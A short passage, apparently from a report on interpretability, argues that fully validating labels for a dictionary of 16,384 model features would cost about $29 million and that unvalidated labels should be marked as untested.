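Using a language model to check the passages and take the teaching test would remove most of the labor cost, but it wouldn't show whether people could use the definition. Even for a dictionary of 16,384 features, full definitions would cost about $29 million. They make sense only for the few features someone plans to rely on, and the database should mark the other labels as untested.
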